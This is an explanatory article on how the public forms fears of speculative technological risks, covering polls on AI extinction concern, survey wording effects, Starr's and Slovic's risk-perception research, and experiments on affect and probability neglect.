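# How the public comes to fear speculative technological risks, and how its fears relate to expert opinion

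## What public concern is and how surveys measure it

People fear some technologies for harms that have never happened. Opponents of nuclear power warned of a reactor disaster long before Chernobyl. Early critics of nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules, imagined machines that would copy themselves without limit, and many people now worry that an artificial intelligence (AI) will escape human control. Since the 1970s psychologists and political scientists have tried to explain where such fears come from, why only some technologies provoke them, and why experts often do not share them. The answers matter to governments because public fear has closed reactors and kept crops off the market. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and the results depend a good deal on the exact question when the subject is this remote from daily life.

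### Why past cases cannot settle a speculative risk

A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm. Its risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A petrol tanker is the same hazard in a locked yard as on an icy road, but the risk is far greater on the road.

A speculative risk is a possible harm whose probability nobody can estimate from past cases, because there are few or none. The term does not imply that the harm is likely or unlikely. For familiar hazards, we can estimate the probability by counting past cases. Last year's road deaths, for example, are a good guide to next year's, because there are many of them and roads change slowly.

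A record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose reactors of some design have run for 1,000 reactor-years without a catastrophe. If the true chance of a catastrophe were p per reactor-year, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)^1000, which stays above 5% for every p up to about 3 in 1,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 100, but it barely distinguishes 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. A fleet of 400 reactors would have a catastrophe every two and a half years on average at the higher of those two rates, and every 2,500 years at the lower.

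Even estimating a reactor's risk from past records assumes that next year's reactors will resemble last year's. That assumption mostly fails for AI systems because they change so fast, and no one could ever compile a record of past human extinctions. Experts, like everyone else, therefore have to judge these risks from models, analogies and argument.

### Four things that polls mix up

News reports use "public concern" for at least four different quantities. The first is the probability a person assigns to a harm. The second, concern in the strict sense, is how worried the person says they are about the harm, which need not rise with the probability. The third is salience, or how high an issue ranks among everything the person cares about, for instance when voting. The fourth is support for a policy, such as a law that requires safety tests.

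How alarmed a person appears in a survey about AI depends on what the survey measures. Suppose a bus driver called Ruth puts the chance that AI ever wipes out humanity at 1%. She still ticks "very concerned", because the death of everyone would be dreadful and she thinks 1% is far too high. She votes on rent and hospital waiting times without thinking about AI, though she would gladly support a safety law. Her brother Dan puts the chance at 30% but ticks "not very concerned", since he expects to be dead by then and can do nothing about it. He opposes the law because he thinks other countries would ignore it. Dan would appear more alarmed than Ruth in a poll about probability, but less alarmed in a poll about concern or policy. Neither would mention AI in a poll about voting priorities.

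Real voters split in much the same way. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% named AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Only about 2% did both, so most of the 6% who named AI must have been thinking of something other than extinction. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Yet in September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent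 safety standards.

"Concerned" is a mild word. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), Americans could choose any number of feelings about advances in AI from a list, and 47% chose "concerned" while 23% chose "scared". Answers also depend on whether the question is about risk to society or to the respondent. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 40% of Americans rated generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% rated it that risky for themselves.

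When surveys ask people for probabilities, the average answer can be misleading. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charitable funders, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A headline that "the public puts the risk at 15%" would describe the views of rather few respondents.

### Who answers, and what the question offers

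Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability sample, they pick people at random from nearly the whole population, by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. For an opt-in panel, they use volunteers who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards, and then adjust the answers to resemble the population's. In an April 2023 poll, for example, Rethink Priorities modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, predicted an answer for each combination of these traits, and weighted each prediction by the number of Americans with that combination. This method works to the extent that the volunteers resemble other people with the same traits. If panel members are more at ease with computers than other people of the same age and education, part of that difference will remain after the adjustment. A bigger sample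 reduces random error but does not correct this kind of error.

Careless respondents also distort poll results, especially for rare opinions. Suppose 3% of people hold some view and one respondent in twenty answers yes or no at random. The poll will report about 5%, nearly double the true share, whereas the result for a view held by half the population would not change. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a much larger discrepancy: 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, against 3% when the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Random answers would explain this gap only if more than a third of respondents gave them. If careless respondents all chose "agree", about 18% would be enough.

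Some people say yes to almost any statement a pollster reads them, a habit called agreement bias. Pollsters usually try to avoid it by offering both sides and asking which comes closer to the person's view. A question that gives only one side's arguments may also push people towards that side. YouGov tested this in April 2023 by randomly giving respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. One had no arguments, one had only the supporters' case, and one had both cases. Support was 57%, 61% and 60% respectively. With only about 330 people in each group, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance, so the test rules out a large effect of one-sided wording but not a modest one.

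Offering a middle option has a much larger effect. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer. Some of them presumably hold a balanced view and others have no view, but we can't tell from the figure how many are in each group.

Survey results can depend on whether a question lists possible answers or asks respondents to write their own. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI. In an earlier YouGov survey that gave Britons a list of causes, about 17% chose AI. Climate change rose from 38% in the YouGov survey to 58% in the open question, probably in part because nearly all respondents to the open question gave three answers, while YouGov's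 averaged about two. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too, which makes its drop more telling. Perhaps people do not think of AI until they see it listed, or they may think of it but fear looking silly.

Last, people will answer questions about things they have never considered, making up an opinion on the spot. One check is to ask the same people the same question months later. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with a panel of American adults, about four months apart. Their answers on whether AI's impact on the country would be good or bad correlated at 0.64, on a scale where made-up answers would score near 0 and perfectly consistent ones 1. Reports of how often they used AI, which is a factual matter but can change in four months, correlated at 0.66. So general attitudes to AI look like real opinions. However, the calculation omits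 about 150 of the panel's 1,241 returning members, presumably because they said "not sure" in at least one wave, and these are the people most likely to make up answers. Annenberg also did not repeat a question about extinction, where made-up answers seem a bigger risk.

### Two polls from April 2023

Two polls in April 2023 seemed to show very different levels of concern among Americans about the dangers of AI. On 3 April, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the chance of AI ending the human race. It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. Later that month, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults and estimated that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI, and that 4% thought it the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

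Critics suspected that the order of YouGov's questions had affected the result, since respondents had just read about a proposed pause in AI research and "profound risks to society and humanity". Within days, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens. This one mentioned the pause later, asked about human extinction in general before bringing up AI, listed AI as one of nine possible causes, and did not ask people who thought extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. The result was again 46%, so question order does not explain the gap with Rethink Priorities.

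The difference between "concerned" and "worry" probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys' results. Someone who says they are concerned about a possibility may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Rethink Priorities objected to YouGov's wording because of this ambiguity, and asked instead how much people worried, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. A person can be concerned about an asteroid strike when they think about it, yet not worry about it from day to day. Rethink Priorities' question was also broader, since "negative effects" includes job losses and much else besides extinction, so it ought to have drawn more worry. It drew less, which suggests that the words about daily life had a large effect on the answers.

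The 4% comes from a different kind of question. Rethink Priorities had people pick only one threat, so AI could be everybody's second choice and still score zero, whereas YouGov's 2023 poll let people be concerned about as many threats as they liked, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. In August 2025, when YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allowed up to three choices, AI got 16%, which falls between the other two results, as one would expect. The results conflict less than they seem to, since even in YouGov's 2023 poll AI came only fifth of nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

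How likely people say a catastrophe is depends on the time frame they are given. When YouGov set no time limit, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. To check whether people were hiding their fears, it also asked them to guess how many other Americans held the ten-year view. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they held it themselves. Some people may have kept quiet about their fears, or they may have guessed too high.

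How much each of these differences contributed is unknown, because nobody randomly assigned people from one sample to the two sets of questions. Both pollsters used opt-in panels, so the cause cannot be that one polled volunteers and the other a random sample, though the volunteers on the two panels may differ. Prompts in general can raise concern. In YouGov's results, only 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, so naming a vivid cause raised concern above the level for all causes together. All these figures are from 2023, and concern has since risen, chiefly among liberals according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

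### What survives a change of wording

Because wording can change the results this much, it helps to compare surveys that ask about AI in different ways. Roser (November 2026) collected recent American surveys that did so and kept only the five with probability samples. Four of them asked for an overall judgement in these forms. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) used the wording on feelings about daily life, and the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) used the version without a middle answer.

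| Survey | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup | Harm and good that AI does | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Harm and good in one's own daily life | 55% | none offered | 34% |

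In the fifth survey, by the polling firm Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In all five surveys, more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

Negative answers outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Much of this difference probably comes from the middle answer, which Quinnipiac did not offer. Quinnipiac found almost four times as many positive people as Pew or Gallup, but less than one and a half times as many negative people as Gallup and hardly more than Pew. So the middle answer seems to draw more from the positive side, with many mild optimists apparently choosing "equal" when they can. The 9% therefore depends partly on the answers offered, not only on how many Americans like AI.

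In 2023, polls disagreed even on whether more people expected harm or good from AI. A Monmouth University poll that January found that 41% of respondents expected more harm than good and 9% more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 31% expecting more harm and 48% more good. The two polls used different samples, and Rethink Priorities offered more levels of good and harm to choose from. Monmouth also described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made respondents imagine something more sinister. By 2026 such reversals are harder to find. Even YouGov, whose opt-in panel would have failed Roser's test, found 46% expecting negative effects on society and 31% expecting positive ones.

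Roser's comparison shows less about extinction because it relies on a single question, from Quinnipiac's September poll. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten humanity's survival, and Ruth would have said "very". But Roser reads the poll's 73% as the share of Americans who "believe there is a risk" to humanity's survival. In Jain's poll that summer, 27% said extinction was likely.

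## Which features of a hazard make people fear it

Polls can show how many people worry about AI, but not why it worries them more than bicycles do. The number of deaths is a poor guide to how much people fear a hazard. Cars kill far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet many people feel less safe near a reactor than on a motorway. Researchers have looked for the features that explain these differences by studying the risks people take and by asking people how they see risks.

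### Starr's thousandfold gap

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr estimated the risk of several activities, in deaths per hour of exposure, and their benefit in dollars. He plotted risk against benefit and drew one curve through voluntary activities, such as skiing, and another through activities he called involuntary, such as using electric power. Because the voluntary curve was much higher, Starr inferred that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the acceptable risk grows with the cube of the benefit, so that people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

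Economists say that behaviour of this kind reveals preferences. It is useful evidence because people have to live with the consequences of their choices, which is not true of their survey answers. But in *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) pointed out that people act on the risk they perceive, whereas accident records measure only the actual risk. If a smoker believes cigarettes are harmless, his smoking doesn't show how much danger he would accept, though his death will count in the statistics. Choices also have many causes besides risk. Starr thought that driving had spread until its risk settled at a level society found acceptable, but Americans' real incomes had risen about fourfold over the same period, so perhaps driving spread because more people could afford cars. Past preferences also may not last, particularly when technology is changing society.

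Starr's result for involuntary risks has a further problem, because the size of a risk people did not choose may show only what companies and governments imposed on them. The label "involuntary" was also odd. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002) remarked in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* that it would make a trip on a car ferry involuntary, while sailing one's own boat is voluntary.

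Reanalysis of Starr's data does not support the figure of 1,000 itself. His curve for involuntary risk rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point could have gone anywhere along the benefit axis. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted curves to the rest, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit and voluntary risk with the 1.8 power. Two such curves must cross, so the ratio between them is not constant, and each doubling of the benefit would shrink the gap nearly twentyfold. The points were also uncertain. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 a head, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and control matter to people, and Starr had attached caveats that many who cited him left out.

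### How ratings become a map

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues took the second route in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They questioned members of a civic group, the League of Women Voters in Oregon, along with the members' husbands. Their method became the psychometric paradigm, which explains perceived risk using people's ratings of hazards on scales such as dread, control and familiarity. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, and they published the results in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

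The researchers begin with a list of hazards, in this case 30 activities and technologies from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rank the list by risk to society, give the least risky item a 10 and score the others against it, so that a 20 means twice as risky. Other participants do the same for benefits. Everyone then rates all 30 items on nine scales from 1 to 7. The researchers average each rating across people, which leaves nine numbers per hazard. Here are the 2013 averages for four hazards, with their risk scores in the last row.

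| What a 7 means | Bicycles | Handguns | Food colouring | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Harm comes later | 3.1 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 2.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Unknown to science | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Controllable by skill or care | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Old and familiar | 6.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Kills many people at once | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
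| Dreaded at a gut level | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| *Perceived risk (lowest = 10)* | 20 | 77 | 17 | 64 |

The last step is factor analysis. Some of the scales rise and fall together. For example, hazards whose harm comes later also tend to be ones that the people exposed know little about. One combined score can replace several such scales. Factor analysis finds the few combined scores, called factors, that preserve most of the variance, a measure of how much the hazards differ from one another. Two factors preserved 80% of the variance in 1978 and 84% in 2013, so the researchers can describe each hazard with two numbers instead of nine and plot it as a point on a map.

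Researchers name the factors themselves, after seeing which scales go together. They came to call one factor "dread" because it combines gut-level dread with catastrophe, death and lack of control. They called the other "unknown" because it combines newness with delayed harm and poor understanding. These names fit the data only roughly. In 1978, lack of control and involuntariness went with the unknown factor, and gut-level dread was split almost evenly between the two factors. By 2013, gut-level dread and lack of control both clearly belonged to the dread factor, as they had in Slovic's own later studies.

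Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) presented the best-known version of the map, with 81 hazards. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste were both dreaded and little understood. Nuclear war and nerve gas were dreaded but well understood, while microwave ovens and caffeine were little understood but not dreaded. Bicycles and downhill skiing were well understood and not dreaded. Slovic found that dread mattered most. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

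### What held up after 35 years

People in 2013 ranked the 30 hazards by risk in much the same order as the League members had. The two rankings correlated at 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Dread again predicted perceived risk.

A British survey supports the idea that people mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths and injuries. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, asked 131 people in Norfolk about thirteen issues. On five-point scales, respondents gave nuclear power, ozone depletion and genetic engineering average ratings of at least 3.7 for riskiness but no more than 2.7 for the deaths and injuries they cause.

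The unknown factor did much worse. In 2013 people thought a hazard *less* risky the more unknown it was, and this effect was about as large as the opposite effect of dread. One reason may be the choice of hazards, which always affects a correlation across them. The poorly understood items on the 1978 list include food colouring and food preservatives, which hardly anyone fears, while everybody knows what a handgun does. The result might have reversed if the list had contained more industrial chemicals and fewer food additives.

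People also read the question about knowledge in different ways. Participants in discussion groups run by Marris and colleagues said that ignorance is bliss, but also that they worry more about things they do not understand, and that companies and officials hide what they know. The same person often held all three views, so an average over such answers is hard to interpret.

In 1978 the League members wanted the largest safety improvements for the hazards they thought riskiest, but in 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant link between perceived risk and desired improvement. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet participants on average said the present level of risk from handguns was about right. Most participants may have been content with that level, or some may have wanted handguns to be far safer while others would have tolerated more danger, so that their answers cancelled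 out in the average.

### Do averages describe anyone?

The average behind any point on the map can hide disagreement. In Norfolk, 41 people called accidents in the home voluntary and 38 called them involuntary. The average rating was 3.0, the midpoint of the scale, although more than half of the sample had chosen one or the other.

Supporters of the psychometric paradigm reported that their factors explained 60% or more of the variance in perceived risk. Sjöberg's main objection was that this was true only of average ratings, and that the factors explained about 20% of the variance in individuals' ratings. Averaging removes the differences between people, so the averages lie closer to a line than the individual ratings do.

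A made-up example shows how. Four people rate three hazards for dread and then for risk:

| Hazard | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Flying | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Nuclear power | 4, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |

The averages lie exactly on a straight line, so their correlation is 1 and dread seems to explain all of the variance in perceived risk. Across the twelve individual pairs of ratings, the correlation is only 0.4, so dread explains 16% of the variance (the square of the correlation). Within any single hazard, dread explains none of it. For example, Carla dreads nuclear power more than Ben does but thinks it is less risky.

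Yet the theory is right about all four of them, since each person finds a hazard riskier the more they dread it. They differ only in how high their ratings are in general. Real people differ in this way too. Sjöberg observed in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* that some people worry about virtually all risks and others about almost none. But neither the averages nor the 16% would change if we swapped the ratings around within each row. Somebody might then have Ben's ratings for cycling and Carla's for the other two hazards, and that person's risk ratings would not rise with dread at all. To tell these cases apart, we have to compare each person's own ratings across the hazards.

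According to *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007), averaging people's ratings does inflate the correlations, but most studies that stopped averaging also changed the question. Instead of asking why people fear one hazard more than another, they asked why some people fear a given hazard more than others do. The two questions can produce very different correlations. In the Norfolk results, riskiness correlated with how delayed the harm was at 0.74 across the thirteen average scores, but at only 0.30 across the 131 people's ratings of sunbathing. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), concluded that the usual factors explain individuals' judgements better than researchers had thought.

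Sjöberg was right that 60% is misleading. His 20% shows that the map predicts poorly which people will be frightened, but not that it is wrong about why reactors frighten people more than bicycles. How well it predicts individuals' fears also varies by issue. Marris and colleagues used all nine scales together to predict individuals' ratings of one issue at a time, and explained between 14% and 50% of the variance for every issue except war.

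### Tampering with nature

Sjöberg also thought that the standard scales had missed a common objection to technologies, which is that they seem unnatural or that humans are meddling with things they should leave alone. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) reported that adding "unnatural risk" improves the model considerably. In some data sets, a person's dread added little predictive power once researchers knew whether the person thought the technology unnatural.

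Sjöberg had a more basic objection to dread as an explanation. People may dread nuclear power because they already think it dangerous, in which case dread is a result of perceived risk and not its cause. A correlation between the two cannot show which causes the other. The objection is a good one, but it also applies to tampering, because someone who already dislikes modified crops has reason to agree that they interfere with nature. Asking all the questions in a single survey cannot settle the direction of cause, and Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argued that repeating a flawed method does not make its results valid. He also concluded that newness contributes little to perceived risk.

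Sjöberg also proposed that people's fear of a technology may depend on whether they think they could manage without it. In December 1864, a few weeks after the railway between Stockholm and Malmö opened, a freight train ran into a passenger train at Sandsjö, killing seven people. Newspapers discussed the accident for months, but there was no campaign to abolish railways. After the reactor accidents at Harrisburg and Chernobyl, many Swedes wanted to phase out nuclear power. Sjöberg suggested that travellers in 1864 had no good alternative to the train, whereas electricity can come from other sources. The two cases differ in too many other ways to establish this. But in two later surveys, people's views on how replaceable a technology was helped predict their attitudes to it, though less than its perceived risk or benefit did.

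### Harms that have never happened

None of the nine scales measures how often a harm has happened, so a speculative risk can score as high as a familiar one, and often higher. Human extinction caused by AI, for example, is fatal and catastrophic by definition, and nobody could avoid it by being careful. It would also be new, and scientists would have no past cases to study. Anyone who rates it on these scales will almost have to put it in the same corner of Slovic's map as radioactive waste. Slovic had already placed DNA technology near the top of the map's unknown axis, although the man-made epidemics that its critics imagined had not occurred.

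"AI" in general is harder to classify, because the term also covers the chatbots on people's phones. In 1999, Sjöberg and his colleagues surveyed Swedes about information technology and found that they thought its risks were much greater for other people than for themselves. That pattern is unusual for a technology but typical of smoking and drinking, where people believe they are in control. The Wisconsin poll of 2026 found a similar gap for generative AI. People may well think of chatbots much as they think of alcohol, and of an AI beyond human control much as they think of a reactor accident. When pollsters ask only about "AI", respondents have to decide which of the two they are rating.

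Three recent studies of AI and robots have borrowed from this tradition. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, developed twelve questions about how dangerous a robot seems, and found that the answers fell into four groups, one of which they called ominousness. For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), researchers asked people to rate their concern about twelve AI risks and the riskiness of ten specific uses. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) used Pew data to sort American adults into groups by how they see AI's risks and benefits. None of the three compares AI with pesticides or reactors on the nine scales, so the place suggested here for an AI catastrophe is inferred from the wording of those scales.

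A high dread score also does not predict when people will become alarmed. Between 1978 and 2013 nuclear power fell from an extreme position on the unknown axis to tenth of the 30 hazards, yet it still had the second-highest risk score. Vaccinations rose on both axes, but people still rated them among the least risky hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber warned against reading too much into such shifts, because both samples were small and the League members were not typical Americans. They suspected that news had caused some of the shifts. For instance, people rated skiing and mountain climbing as much more catastrophic in 2013 than in 1978, and the press had recently covered two deadly avalanches. If news can change the ratings, an explanation of public fear must also explain the ratings themselves.

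The rise in concern about AI since 2023 poses the same problem. An AI catastrophe would have been just as deadly in 2023 as in 2026, so its deadliness cannot explain why more people are worried. AI has meanwhile become more familiar, which should have lowered its score on the unknown factor. People may now see AI as less controllable than before, but researchers cannot tell that from a single survey. They would need to have the same people rate AI on the nine scales every year and check whether their dread rises before or after their concern.

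## How feelings shape judgements of rare and catastrophic harm

Surveys cannot show whether dread leads people to think a technology is dangerous or results from that belief. Experiments can provide better evidence, because researchers can change what people know or how long they have to think, and see which of their judgements change. Such experiments suggest that feelings affect judgements of risk, and that people facing a frightening outcome often give little weight to how likely it is. Scholars disagree about whether this makes people too afraid of harms that have never happened, or not afraid enough.

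### Risky, therefore useless

*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that the riskier people think a technology is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. The pattern was linked to whether they liked the technology overall. People judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by whether it feels good or bad, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Actual risk and benefit, by contrast, probably go together. Governments tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things still in use, such as cars, are mostly useful.

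The same pattern could arise without any feeling. When asked how risky cars are, a careful person might subtract the benefits and report what is left. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to rule this out by hurrying people, since weighing pros and cons takes time and a feeling comes at once. They had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, and gave 28 of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. The correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07, but the groups are too small to give a reliable figure for any single item. Correlations calculated for each student across the items averaged −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the other, a difference of borderline statistical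 significance.

In a second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.3 to 6.0, although they had read nothing about its benefits. But the passages shifted the rating they were aimed at only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

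*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 Americans and Britons. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results. The table gives the average change in the rating that each passage did not mention.

| What people read | Rating not mentioned | Change |
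|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The first three results fit the affect heuristic, but it predicts a rise for the last. The Oregon students had shown the same exception for two of the three technologies. Perhaps hearing that something has little use does not stir much feeling, or perhaps people know that dangerous things are seldom allowed unless they are useful. Either way, opponents who persuade people that a technology is dangerous will also make it look less useful, but persuading people that it is useless will not make it look more dangerous.

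Neither team showed that feelings cause the link. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", so any change of opinion would move both ratings. The time-pressure experiment is better evidence about feelings, but it was much smaller, and the replication did not repeat it.

### What comes to mind

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. In a chapter on errors in judging global catastrophes, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates it by asking whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter. Most people say more start with R, because "rope" comes to mind more easily than "word", but more have R as their third letter.

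People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember examples of it. This usually works, because common things are easy to remember, but it misleads people when their memories are fresh or have faded. Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then falls steadily, even though their houses are still on the same fault. Repeated news stories can have a similar effect, and when people repeat each other's alarm, the result is an availability cascade.

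People have no real examples of a speculative risk to remember, so they may think it impossible, or they may rely on films and near misses instead. We cannot predict which they will do from the availability heuristic alone.

### The price of a 1% chance

Availability leads people to misjudge the probability of a harm, whereas people showing what Sunstein calls probability neglect hardly consider the probability and react to how bad the outcome would be. The two are easy to distinguish in theory, but a person who refuses to fly after a plane crash could be showing either.

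The best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The outcome was losing $20 for some people and a painful but harmless electric shock for others. The table gives the median answers beside the expected loss of money, which is $20 multiplied by the chance of losing it.

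| Chance | Expected loss of money | Paid to avoid losing $20 | Paid to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.20 | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $19.80 | $18 | $10 |

When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose 18-fold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. People would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock, so the shock is about as bad as losing $10, and avoiding a 1% chance of it should be worth about 10 cents. The typical person offered $7, or 70 times that. People also overpaid to avoid a small chance of losing money, but only fivefold.

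Each person saw only one probability, so nobody had to explain why a 1% chance was worth almost as much as a 99% chance. That makes the number easier to ignore, but the people asked about money also saw only one probability. A better objection is that money is easier to multiply, since 1% of $20 is easier to work out than 1% of a shock. *Valuing Money and Things* similarly argues that people are less sensitive to probability whenever the outcome is something other than money, whatever they feel about it. The dispute matters little for catastrophes. Mass death is both frightening and hard to price, so both explanations predict that people will give too little weight to its probability.

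In an experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the average answer was $71 for a risk of one in a million and $194 for one in 100,000. When he called the cancer gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $133 and $241. Payments rose far less than the tenfold increase in risk, by 173% in the plain version and 81% in the gruesome one. With so few students, the difference between those two increases could be due to chance.

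People hardly distinguish between small chances even when nothing gruesome is involved. In a study that Sunstein cites, they offered about the same insurance premium against a risk of one in 100,000 as against one in ten million. Strong feelings seem to raise the general level of concern. In another study he cites, researchers described equal risks from nuclear waste and from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. People saw the waste as a much greater threat. The outrage it provoked affected their sense of the threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

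The probability of harm can also affect how people act without much affecting how they feel. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that most theories of choice give emotion too small a role. In experiments, people waiting for a real electric shock became physically more tense when the shock was going to be stronger, but not when it was more likely. In a study of risky investments, people offered less when the odds were worse, although their reported worry hardly changed.

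### Too much fear or too little?

The people in these experiments knew what a shock or a cancer was, but some catastrophes are so rare that nobody has lived through one. Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, has argued since 2016 that people underreact to them. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a lecture summary from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, contrasts this problem with the tragedy of the commons, in which each fisherman gains by catching more until the lake is empty. Fishermen can see the stocks falling and learn to agree on limits, but nobody can learn that way from a catastrophe that happens only once.

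Wiener argues that if people worry about what they can recall, they will not worry about something that has never happened. He adds that people are numb to large numbers. A billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a million, so the largest disasters get far less attention than their size deserves. Lastly, the threat of punishment cannot prevent a catastrophe that leaves no one to punish or be punished. Even a disaster well short of extinction can cause more damage than those responsible could ever pay for. A company worth $10 billion stands to lose the same amount whether it does $20 billion of damage or $20 trillion.

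The point about punishment is the most secure of the three, but it explains why companies and governments take risks, not why the public fails to fear them, and it would hold even if everyone were terrified. Numbness is also weaker support than it seems, because people who feel no worse about a billion deaths than about a million might be either indifferent to both or horrified by both. The argument from memory assumes that nothing else, such as a film, can take the place of a remembered disaster.

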